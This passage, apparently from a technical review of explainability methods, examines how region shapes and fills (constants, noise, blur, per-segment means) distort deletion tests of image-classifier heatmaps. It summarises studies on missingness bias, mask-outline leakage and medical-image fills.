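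Gevaert and colleagues also applied segments to Sensitivity-n, a test that removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates each set's total heatmap score with the fall in the output. When each set contains thousands of scattered pixels, the totals are nearly equal, so there is little variation to correlate. The totals vary much more when the sets are made of whole segments, and they found a better signal-to-noise ratio on large pictures. IROF is still used, for example in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024).

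### Squares and superpixels on the same pictures

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared groupings on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with about 200 regions per ImageNet picture and a grey fill. They tested squares, SLIC and Quickshift, a superpixel algorithm that doesn't aim for segments of equal size. They took the order of replacement from existing maps of which areas matter for each class. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve.

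| Grouping | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Last column minus the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 0.247 |
| SLIC | 0.418 | 0.234 | 0.702 | 0.468 |
| Quickshift | 0.463 | 0.137 | 0.787 | 0.650 |

When the regions were squares, replacing them at random did more damage than replacing the most relevant ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the scattered squares looking like a maze or a crossword puzzle, which are both ImageNet classes. The most relevant squares tend to be next to each other and don't form such a pattern. With either kind of superpixel, replacing the most relevant regions first did more damage than replacing regions at random, as expected.

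The wide gap for Quickshift is harder to interpret. Balasubramanian and Feizi rank segments by the sum of their heatmap values and count steps in segments, so the MoRF order tends to start with large segments and the LeRF order with small ones. Both tendencies widen the gap even if the heatmap is no better. Results from a second ResNet-50, whose training had included grey patches, support this reading. With squares, random order no longer did more damage than MoRF (0.723 against 0.624), so the crossword effect had largely gone. The gap between MoRF and LeRF was still only 0.183 with squares, compared with 0.626 with Quickshift.

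Rieger and Hansen suspected that the choice of superpixel algorithm makes little difference to IROF, because Quickshift gave similar results in preliminary trials, but they called for a more thorough study. The difference between SLIC and Quickshift in this table is a reason to be cautious about assuming that, even if segment size explains part of the difference.

### Object-like segments and their silhouettes

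Segment Anything, a neural network released by Meta in 2023, outlines objects and their parts in almost any picture. Grouping pixels by its segments assumes that the classifier relies on whole objects or parts, which may be wrong if, for instance, the classifier recognises a dog by a small patch of fur. The tester also has to run a second large network on every picture. The number of segments varies with the picture's content, so Blücher and colleagues had to select pictures with about 75 segments under each grouping to compare shapes fairly.

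They replaced regions in random order and measured how much of the original class score remained, using squares, SLIC at compactness 1 and 0.1, and Segment Anything. With simple fills, such as the dataset's average colour or content from another picture, more of the score remained when Segment Anything defined the regions. With inpainting, less of the score remained for more flexible shapes, because the inpainted content fitted its surroundings less well. Region shape had the smallest effect of the choices they compared, and they consider Segment Anything generally not worth the extra computation.

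A higher remaining score may mean that the altered image is less unusual for the network, or that the outline of the replaced area reveals the object. If a grey area has the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses, the network can still predict "sunglasses" after all their pixels have been replaced. The MoRF curve then stays high, and a heatmap that ranked the sunglasses first is scored too low. Blücher and colleagues relate their result to this leakage of class information through the mask, a problem analysed in the paper that introduced the ROAD test.

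To isolate the effect of the mask's outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the object in each picture exactly and measured the network's accuracy. Then they cut the mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and measured again. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's shape. The comparison isn't perfect, because rearranging the mask exposes parts of the object, so they compared the rearranged mask's effect across several ways of masking.

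Covering sunglasses and obelisks in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than keeping the masked area out of the network's calculations. The colour helped as well as the outline, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. An outline can also mislead the network, which often classified a prairie grouse covered in black as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. The outline revealed little for pizzas and crates, because the mask covered most of the picture.

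Superpixels can produce the same silhouette because they follow the object's edge. Once the test has replaced every segment inside the object with one colour, the full outline is visible. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels leave only a coarse, stepped outline.

### Filling each segment with its own mean colour

Uniform segments cause another problem if the tester fills each one with its own average colour, because the fill barely changes the image. LIME, an explanation method that hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple linear model to the results, uses this fill by default. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness 10, 12, 30 and 32. As one segment, they all become 21, and the squared changes add up to 404. As two segments of two, they become 11, 11, 31 and 31, and the squared changes add up to only 4. With one pixel per segment, nothing changes. SLIC worsens the problem because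 it looks for segments of uniform colour.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, measured the effect on 100 ImageNet pictures with Inception v3, a convolutional network. They resized each to 256 × 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide it into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. They hid anywhere from none to all of the segments, with 20 random selections at each step, and recorded the mean squared difference between the top class's original and new probabilities.

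They tried eight colourings:

- six fixed colours: black, white, red, green, blue and pink
- a random colour for each segment
- each segment's own mean colour.

The first seven colourings gave similar curves regardless of the number of segments. Filling each segment with its own mean changed the prediction less than any of them did, and the difference grew as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. In one picture of a husky, filling all segments but one with their own means lowered the probability of "Eskimo dog" from 83% to 77%, while filling them with black lowered it to 9%.

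Part of the black fill's larger effect may come from how unnatural the picture looks. But the 77% is hard to explain unless much of the dog remained recognisable. The mean colours form a coarse mosaic of the picture, and where segments follow an object's edge, the change in colour keeps that edge visible. With 40 segments, each covers about 1,600 pixels. IROF's 300 segments would be far smaller, so filling each with its own mean colour would hide even less. IROF avoids this problem by filling segments with the average colour of the whole dataset.

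### Smooth and hard edges

A replaced region usually has a sharp edge, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found unusually strong responses along such edges in ResNet-50's early layers. One remedy is to fade the fill out across the border, as RISE does when it makes heatmaps by hiding random combinations of squares.

Pihlgren and Främling studied segmentation and smoothing together, using the first validation image of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). They made heatmaps from a 7 × 7 grid or from SLIC with 49 centres. They smoothed the masks either by enlarging a small grid or with a Gaussian filter ($\sigma = 10$ pixels), which averages each point with its neighbours. Testing more than 300 combinations of settings took nearly a billion runs of the networks.

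They compared two ways of scoring pixels. One gives all pixels in a segment the same score, so the heatmap has hard edges. The other gives pixel $p$ a weighted average of the segment scores $w_s$,

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p},$$

where $M_s^p$ is how strongly replacing segment $s$ affects pixel $p$. A pixel affected equally by two segments with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4. The table gives the ABPC in percent (higher is better), for Gaussian masks and two ways of calculating segment scores.

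| Regions | Heatmap edges | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid | Hard | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 7 × 7 grid | Smooth | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| 49 SLIC segments | Hard | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| 49 SLIC segments | Smooth | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Switching from squares to SLIC superpixels gained more than two points when the heatmap had hard edges, but only 1.0 to 1.4 when it had smooth ones. Smoothing the edges gained about two points with squares and 0.8 with SLIC. The two ways of calculating scores never differed by more than one point. With squares, enlarging the mask worked about as well as the Gaussian filter.

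These results support superpixels and smooth scores for making heatmaps, but they don't show how best to replace regions in a test. Pihlgren and Främling smoothed the masks in every combination, so they had no hard-edged masks for comparison. They evaluated all the heatmaps by replacing individual pixels in ten stages, without fading.

Fading also removes less of a region's content. If a tester replaces a single 32 × 32 square of the 7 × 7 grid and fades the replacement with a Gaussian filter with $\sigma = 10$, the pixel at the square's centre keeps about 21% of its original value. A pixel at the middle of one side keeps about 56%, and the fill spreads into the neighbouring squares. Replacing several adjacent squares removes more of their interior, so the amount removed at each step depends on where the earlier replacements were.

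## What happens when regions are filled with a constant or with noise?

The simplest fills do not depend on what the region originally contained. A constant fill gives every pixel the same colour, and a noise fill gives each pixel a random one. Both are fast and need no second model. Most of the tests described so far use one or the other.

### The simple fills defined

Pixel values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) in each of the three colour channels.

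| Fill | What each replaced pixel becomes |
|---|---|
| Black | 0 in every channel |
| Dataset mean | The average colour of all pixels in all images, usually a grey |
| Per-location mean | The average colour, over all images, at that pixel's position |
| One random colour | A single colour, picked at random for each picture |
| Uniform noise | A new random colour for each pixel, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely in each channel |
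| Dirichlet noise | A new random colour for each pixel, from a distribution that follows the colours of photographs |
| Histogram noise | The colour of another pixel of the same picture, picked at random |

Papers use the names of constant fills loosely. Many networks take images that have been rescaled by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Filling a region with zeros before rescaling makes it black, but doing so afterward sets it to the dataset mean. Zeros give the mean in Gevaert and colleagues' work and black in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026).

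The term "uniform noise" is just as ambiguous. In 2015, Samek and colleagues drew each colour channel from its full range, 0 to 1, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Gevaert and colleagues describe the same distribution, but for images already rescaled by the dataset's mean and standard deviation. If they added the noise after rescaling, every noisy pixel would lie between the dataset's mean and one standard deviation above it. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of that noise would be less than a quarter of Samek's.

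Samek and colleagues call the per-location mean "constant", although neighbouring pixels can get slightly different values. They found that some pixels near the top of the picture average more than 0.55, because photographs often have bright sky there. With the Dirichlet scheme, they tried to make noise that follows such statistics. A beta distribution can be fitted to the observed values of one colour channel. The Dirichlet distribution extends it to several numbers but requires them to add up to 1, whereas the three channels of a white pixel add up to 3. Samek and colleagues therefore used a modified version with four numbers, but they don't give its formula, so nobody can reproduce this fill exactly from the paper.

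Histogram noise keeps the colours of an image but destroys their arrangement. Wasala (2025), in *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection*, uses it to fill real gaps in satellite images by sampling from the valid pixels of the same image. A second method in that paper samples from a normal distribution centred on each channel's median, with that channel's standard deviation.

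Fills also differ in how much they change a pixel. If the fill has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a pixel of brightness $v$ changes by an average squared amount of

$$(v - m)^2 + s^2.$$

For a constant, $s^2$ is zero. For uniform noise it is 1/12, or about 0.08.

| Original brightness | Black | Mid-grey | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

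Filling regions with any constant, not only grey, leaves some of them almost unchanged, so a heatmap that correctly ranks such a region first gets no credit. Uniform noise changes every region by at least 0.08. By the same formula, filling a whole picture with values drawn from its own histogram produces twice the average squared change of filling it with its mean colour.

There is little reason to consider any of these fills neutral. Jain and colleagues attribute the popularity of black to the idea that inputs near zero contribute nothing in a simple model. They object that the choice is arbitrary once the model adds constant terms or only part of the picture is black. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection to grey. An entirely grey picture may give a classifier little information, but grey pixels can form informative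 shapes, and a classifier built to find grey boxes would treat the fill as its target.

### Four fills on SUN397

The first direct comparison of fills is in the appendix to the 2015 paper by Samek and colleagues. They tested uniform noise, Dirichlet noise, the per-location mean and a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$ pixels on scene photographs from SUN397. For each photograph, they computed a heatmap by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), replaced regions in both most-relevant-first (MoRF) and least-relevant-first (LeRF) order, and recorded the output of the network's last linear layer.

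Samek and colleagues judged the fills by ABPC, the area between the two curves. With blur, the MoRF curve stayed relatively flat, so the network could still classify pictures whose most relevant regions had been blurred. Blur is the only one of the four fills that keeps local information. The per-location mean did not lower the score abruptly either. Both kinds of noise lowered it much more and had clearly larger ABPC values, and they concluded that noise removes information effectively. They also justified using uniform noise in their main experiments on the principle that a region should count as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

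The comparison covers one dataset and one heatmap method, and its results are shown as curves, without a table of ABPC values. Samek and colleagues note that ABPC depends on the heatmap and the scoring function as well as the fill. If the fill is chosen because it best separates the two orders for LRP heatmaps, using it to compare LRP with other methods may slightly favour LRP.

The scores are also raw outputs, which the network normally converts into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the classes' outputs. If noise lowers every class's output by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. Part of the larger drop under noise could therefore come from lower outputs for all classes rather than lower confidence in the original class.

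### Does noise remove more information, or confuse the network more?

The larger drop under noise could mean that noise removes more information or that it confuses the network more. The LeRF curve helps to separate these explanations. If noise confused the network wherever it appeared, replacing the least relevant regions would do as much damage as replacing the most relevant ones, and the gap between the two would close.

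Suppose that after 20 steps, the loss of evidence has lowered the score by 0.30 in the MoRF order and by 0.05 in the LeRF order, so the gap is 0.25. If confusion from the noise lowers both curves by a further 0.10, the gap is still 0.25. The confusion cancels out only when it is the same in both orders. If it lowers the score by 0.25 in the relevant regions and by 0.10 in the irrelevant ones, the gap grows to 0.40, although the evidence removed is the same.

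Noise probably disturbs the model by different amounts in relevant and irrelevant regions. The relevant regions often lie together on one object, where noise also disturbs the filters that overlap the object's remaining pixels. The irrelevant regions may include smooth sky, which noise changes more drastically than it changes foliage. The first effect inflates ABPC and the second reduces it, and we can't tell from the two curves which is larger. If noise confuses the model very strongly, it can also push both curves to their minimum and shrink the gap between them, as the harsher fill did in the three-region example.

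The SUN397 curves weakly suggest that the noise itself confused the classifier. Under noise, the LeRF curve also fell faster than with the per-location mean or blur, although the regions replaced first should have held little evidence. This isn't conclusive because cluttered scenes hold evidence almost everywhere, as Samek and colleagues point out. Unlike a MoRF curve alone, a large ABPC shows that location matters, but it doesn't show how much of the fall comes from lost information.

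Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same test. A low MoRF score tends to come with a high LeRF score, and both are good. They therefore recommend running only one of the two to save computation. That may be reasonable for ranking heatmaps once the fill has been chosen, but running only one removes the test's only check on the fill.

They also measured how far different fills agree on ImageNet. The rank correlation between scores with the dataset mean and scores with noise was 0.85 for deletion and 0.54 for insertion. They stopped deletion after 15% of the pixels, so at least 85% of each picture was original. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of fill. If they applied the same limit there, as their formulas suggest, at least 85% of each picture was fill, which would explain why the choice of fill mattered more for insertion.

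### Edges made by noise

Noise puts a sharp edge between almost every pair of neighbouring pixels. A 9 × 9 square contains 144 pairs of side-by-side pixels, and another 36 pairs straddle its border. A constant fill can create edges only at the 36 border pairs, while uniform noise can create them at all 180. Two neighbouring noisy pixels differ on average by a third of the full brightness range.

Convolutional networks typically detect edges in their first layer. A simple edge filter adds up the right column of a 3 × 3 window and subtracts the left column. At an object's outline, where brightness changes by 0.2, its response is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The response is zero inside a constant fill, but inside uniform noise it varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6/12} \approx 0.71$, so at about 40% of positions it is stronger than the response to the outline.

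This affects classes that the network recognises by their contours more than classes it recognises by colour. A bottle against a plain wall has a long, faint outline. Replacing the wall next to the bottle with noise leaves the bottle's pixels intact but surrounds part of the outline with stronger false edges. Networks such as VGG-16 keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which may come from a false edge. In a LeRF test, the score would then fall even though the replaced background held no evidence, and a heatmap that correctly ranked the background last would get a worse rating.

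Gevaert and colleagues also warn about the abrupt changes that constants and noise add, but how much these changes affect any particular class has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from one filter. For classes that the network recognises by fine texture, noise may instead work much as intended, because it destroys the texture.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues found that confusing the network pushes its predictions toward particular unrelated classes, an effect they called missingness bias. This matters more than if the network simply became uncertain.

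They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with 22 million. They took every fifth picture of ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and removed 16 × 16 patches one after another, painting them black for ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They tried three removal orders, which were random, most salient first and least salient first. The salience ranking always came from a ResNet-50 heatmap, so both networks lost the same patches in the same order.

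In one example, ResNet-50 classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or, in one case, a sea slug. As with the scattered grey squares in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tests, ResNet-50 seems to have classified the pattern of missing patches instead of the visible parts of the animal.

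The same thing happened across the dataset. After the random removal of half of each picture, ResNet-50's predictions piled up in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the predicted classes,

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of pictures assigned to class $c$. Entropy is highest when the network uses all classes equally often, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 9.97 bits. If half of all predictions went to just three classes in equal parts, and the rest were spread evenly, it would fall to 6.77 bits. ResNet-50's entropy dropped severely as the black patches accumulated, whichever order they came in, while that of ViT-S stayed high.

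ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content can't be the main cause of the changes. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, to measure how close each new class was to the old one. By the time 25% of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones, while ViT-S tended to predict related classes when its predictions changed.

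### Heatmaps that look no better than random

The bias affects explanations twice, because many methods fill regions to make a heatmap and testers fill regions again to evaluate it. Jain and colleagues studied both effects with LIME, running the network on 1,000 randomly masked versions of each picture.

They first made LIME heatmaps by filling removed patches with each of eight colours, formed by setting each of the three channels to 0 or 1. For all 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top-ranked patches using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches shared by both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05. For ResNet-50, heatmaps made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly because patches were removed by dropping their tokens, which involves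 no colour.

In the second experiment they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many pictures kept their original prediction. They tried four rankings for each network:

- its own LIME heatmap
- a heatmap from a network of the same design, trained from a different random start
- a heatmap from the other type of network
- a random ranking.

For ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. For ViT-S, its own heatmap did best, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet-50 heatmap and the random ranking had little effect. A second heatmap method, which searches for the smallest mask that lowers the class score, also looked no better than random on ResNet-50.

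Jain and colleagues blame the test, in which the black patches changed the predictions more than the importance of the removed regions did. The LIME heatmaps may also have been poor, since LIME made them with the same black patches. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blackened made the four rankings distinguishable again, and its own heatmap was best. Retraining improves both the heatmap and the test, so this result doesn't separate the two causes.

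### Other colours, sizes and shapes

The appendices show how far the bias depends on the details.

| Change to the experiment | Bias in the convolutional network |
|---|---|
| Dataset mean, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for each pixel | About as strong as with black |
| Gaussian blur with σ = 10 | Weaker, but still present |
| Patches 14, 28, 32 or 56 pixels wide | Present at every size, weaker for very large patches |
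| 50 SLIC superpixels in black | Still strong |
| ResNet-18, Inception v3, VGG-16, or a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes | Similar to the standard ResNet-50 |
| Retraining with half of the patches black | Much weaker |

Giving each pixel a random colour biased the network here about as much as black did, even though this kind of noise did best on SUN397. This strengthens the suspicion that confusion caused part of the fall in 2015. Blur did better partly because it leaves some of the content visible. With superpixels, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the crossword effect mostly disappeared, but Jain and colleagues still found a strong bias, so the grid can't be the only source of bias.

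Jain and colleagues' main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, because they black out patches for ResNet-50 but drop the tokens for ViT-S. They therefore also tested ViT-S with black patches. It showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so the transformer's advantage comes partly from the network itself. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

They found the same difference in MS-COCO, where each picture has several labelled objects rather than ImageNet's single label. They removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO photographs and checked whether the network still predicted the other objects. Covering the people with black boxes changed ResNet-50's predictions for the other objects more than dropping tokens changed ViT-S's.

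### Does the bias persist in newer models?

These results date from 2022 and describe networks trained with random crops and horizontal flips, but without pasting patches from one picture into another. Many later classifiers train on pictures altered this way. They may well be less vulnerable, at least to fills that resemble their training, since retraining on black patches reduced the bias so much.

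Later work has confirmed parts of the result, but on old model designs. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows selected examples of masked pictures that vision transformers classify correctly after dropping tokens but ResNet-50, a 2015 design, gets wrong. ResNet-50's wrong answers are plausible categories, unlike the "maze" and "carton" predictions reported in 2022.

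Sridhar and colleagues ran a fuller test on medical images. They trained ViT-B/16, a larger vision transformer, to tell brain scans with tumours from healthy ones, and painted patches of the scans black. As more patches turned black, the model's predictions shifted toward "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. Using a transformer therefore doesn't protect a test from the effects of black patches. The breast-scan experiment by Poolpol and colleagues, in which black patches made heatmaps look hardly better than chance, also suggests that black patches can distort results.

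They measure the bias as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often the network predicts each class on masked pictures ($q_c$) and on clean ones ($p_c$):

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If the network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy, $D$ is 0.19 when it classifies 80% of the masked scans as healthy, and 0.37 when it classifies 90% as healthy. However many predictions change, $D$ is zero if equal numbers switch in each direction between "tumour" and "healthy". Also, when a black patch hides the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, so some drift isn't bias. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this second objection by showing that the drift persists when they don't mask the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

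Replacing black with the mean colour gave inconsistent results across the paper's datasets. The paper's own remedy keeps the pictures as they are and corrects the network's outputs with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the list of class scores. It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a randomly masked picture matches the network's prediction for the clean one. This reduced the measured bias, often by more than retraining did. Using separate corrections for different fractions of masked area worked better than using a single one.

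In pixel flipping, though, the correction could hide part of the drop in the prediction that the test is supposed to measure. It is fitted to restore the original prediction, so it also learns to restore predictions that changed because the evidence was removed.

### When black or grey is itself a diagnosis

In medical images, brightness often has a fixed meaning, and a fill can imitate a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) discusses oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet as a patient swallows. Low values can mean that the normal wave of muscle contractions is absent, which is the disease the network should detect. In a chest X-ray, a missing lung boundary can be the sign of a collapsed lung.

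When the diseased area is already dark, painting it black changes little, so a correct heatmap gets a flat MoRF curve. Painting a healthy area black may add a sign of disease and raise the score. The drift can therefore go either way. Black patches pushed predictions for the brain scans toward "healthy", but in a manometry recording they could suggest disease.

Geiger and colleagues ran deletion tests on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans with three fills: the image's mean, its midrange (halfway between its darkest and brightest values), and the average at each position across all training images from healthy patients. In a scan that is mostly black with a few bright spots, the mean is a dark grey, while the midrange is brighter than most of the picture. The results varied with the fill, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing between them.

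They also built a reference heatmap by setting every score outside the experts' outline of the disease to zero in an integrated gradients heatmap. They expected it to do well, but it was not consistently among the best, particularly when the test removed single top-ranked pixels. Either the network uses information outside the outline or the fill distorts its output, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They therefore decided not to use deletion tests to judge whether heatmaps are medically meaningful. Medical meaningfulness is a stricter aim than faithfulness, but the dependence on the fill is a problem when testing for either.

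A network can also learn to associate a fill value with a label during training. In the satellite images that Wasala studied, the number of missing pixels was related to whether the image was labelled "methane plume", so a network could use the gaps as evidence. If a tester then filled regions of such images with the placeholder value used for missing pixels, each step would add evidence for one of the labels.

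One check for such effects is to classify a picture made entirely of fill. Geiger and colleagues say a reference image has "basic missingness" if it gives a nearly neutral output for the class in question. Passing this check is not enough for pixel flipping, where the fill covers only part of the picture. For medical images, Geiger and colleagues also require the reference to be a plausible image and to differ from the original only in the signs of disease. A single colour or random noise can't meet either condition.

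## What does blurring remove from a region, and what does it leave?

Blurring, a common fill along with constants and noise, calculates each new pixel from the old ones, so part of the content survives. How much depends on the strength of the blur, the size of the region and software details that papers often omit.

### The Gaussian blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve,

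$$g_\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $d$ is the distance in pixels and $\sigma$ sets the width. A pixel at distance $\sigma$ has 61% of the central pixel's weight, and one at distance $3\sigma$ has 1%. The software blurs each colour channel separately.

Much of the later work follows Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, which searches for the smallest mask that makes a classifier lose an object. The mask gives each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep). The blurred version of picture $x$ is then

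$$[\Phi(x; m)](u) = \int g_{\sigma_0 (1 - m(u))}(v-u)\, x(v)\, dv, \qquad \sigma_0 = 10.$$

The published formula has $m(u)$ where this one has $1 - m(u)$. Taken literally, the published version would blur exactly the pixels that the same mask keeps under the paper's constant and noise fills.

Where $m(u) = 0$, the pixel gets the full blur, with $\sigma = 10$. Where $m(u) = 1$, the blur width is zero and the pixel is unchanged. A value of 0.5 gives a blur with $\sigma = 5$, which removes fine detail. Averaging the original with a fully blurred copy would instead keep half the contrast of every detail. The two methods give the same picture if the mask contains only zeros and ones, as it does in most tests.

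### Why testers prefer blur

The main advantage of blurring a region is that it doesn't add hard edges to the image. *Poly-CAM* describes a blurred starting image as generally preferred for insertion, because a uniform colour introduces sharp artificial edges. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, add that blurring keeps the altered images closer to the data manifold, the range of images that resemble real ones.

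Fong and Vedaldi wanted to change images in ways that could plausibly occur in photography. With a constant fill, their search sometimes found a mask that added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left in place the pole it should have removed.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, also give a mathematical argument for blur. Applying a Gaussian blur to a whole picture adds no spurious structure, in the sense that no local peak in brightness gets brighter and no local dip gets darker as $\sigma$ grows. Among symmetric kernels (sets of weights), only the Gaussian combines this property with continuity in $\sigma$ and consistent behaviour under repeated blurring. The guarantee doesn't cover a blurred patch pasted into a sharp picture, because pasting creates a new border.

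Xu and colleagues also tested whether blurred pictures are more natural inputs for a network than noisy ones. They took 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, sharpened them gradually from a fully blurred state, and recorded the last wrong class the network predicted before settling on the right one. In WordNet, these wrong classes were on average 8.59 steps from the correct class, compared with 9.17 when the pictures emerged from noise. This supports using blur, but the difference is small and only just passed their significance test. The test also used wholly blurred pictures, whereas pixel flipping mixes blurred and sharp regions.

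### Which patterns survive

Consider a pattern of vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a wave with a period of $T$ pixels, so that an 8-pixel pattern has four light pixels followed by four dark ones. Near each light stripe, the blur averages in some of the neighbouring dark stripes. The result is a wave with the same period and position but less contrast. The fraction that remains is

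$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-v^2/(2\sigma^2)} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right) dv = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 3$ and $T = 8$, the exponent is $-2\pi^2 \times 9/64 = -2.78$, which leaves 6% of the contrast.

| Period of the pattern | σ = 3 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | 84% | 15% | 0% |
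| 100 pixels | 98% | 82% | 45% |
| 224 pixels | 100% | 96% | 85% |

Blurring halves the contrast of patterns with a period of about $5.3\sigma$, or 53 pixels when $\sigma = 10$. Fur, lettering and sharp outlines consist largely of shorter periods, so they disappear first. Blurring preserves the average colour and brightness of large areas and the coarse arrangement of light and dark parts.

Blurring does almost nothing to a region that is already smooth. A uniform wall stays the same, and so does a wall that gets steadily darker from left to right, because each pixel's darker neighbours on one side balance its lighter neighbours on the other. Constant fills have the same weakness in regions that are already close to the fill colour.

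A larger $\sigma$ removes more from the region but loses the advantages of blur. As $\sigma$ goes to infinity, every pixel approaches the average colour of the whole picture (*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024), so the blur becomes a constant fill.

### Is a fully blurred picture empty?

One way to choose $\sigma$ is to blur the whole picture and check that the network no longer recognises it. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses $\sigma = 10$ and reports a class probability of about zero for the blurred picture. This test doesn't show that a single blurred region carries no information about the class when the rest of the picture is sharp. For example, a brown blur between a dog's sharp head and tail may still support "dog", even though the blur means little by itself.

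Some tests rescale the scores in a way that hides whatever the full blur leaves. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, convert each probability $p$ to

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p - p_{\text{blur}}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{blur}}},$$

limited to between 0 and 1, where $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{blur}}$ are the probabilities for the original and the fully blurred picture. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.40. A half-blurred picture with a probability of 0.65 then scores 0.50, and the fully blurred one scores 0, although the network still gives the class a probability of 0.40. Rescaling makes pictures easier to compare, but a reader who sees only the rescaled curve can't tell that blurring left much of the evidence in place.

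### Which heatmaps does a blur test favour?

Blurring with $\sigma = 10$ changes an 8-pixel pattern about 31 times as much, in mean squared difference, as a 100-pixel pattern with the same original contrast. The test therefore tends to favour heatmaps that mark edges and texture, and may miss evidence in colour or large shapes.

Suppose a network recognises a school bus mainly by a large yellow area and partly by the lettering. Completely removing the yellow area lowers the score by 0.60, and removing the lettering lowers it by 0.20. Blurring the yellow area leaves most of the yellow, so the score falls by only 0.05, but blurring the lettering still lowers it by the full 0.20.

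| Regions replaced | Blur, yellow first | Blur, lettering first | Full removal, yellow first | Full removal, lettering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AOPC | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The heatmap that ranks the lettering first wins the comparison under blur but loses it under full removal. It correctly marks where the network depends on fine detail, but a tester who wants to know which regions the network uses would draw the wrong conclusion from the blur test.

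Real classes differ in the same way. When Xu and colleagues gradually sharpened pictures, most of the evidence for "steel arch bridge" appeared between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$, and most of the evidence for "Maltese dog" appeared between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$. The dogs and bridges were about equally large in their pictures, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Blurring with $\sigma = 3$ would remove much of what identifies the dog but leave most of what identifies the bridge. This may partly explain why blurring with $\sigma = 3$ gave such a flat MoRF curve for the scene photographs in SUN397.

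Xu and colleagues also give an example involving colour, with two heatmaps for the same network and the same picture of a baboon. The heatmap based on the change from grey to colour marked the pink face and rump, while the one based on blurring marked the shape of the head and limbs.

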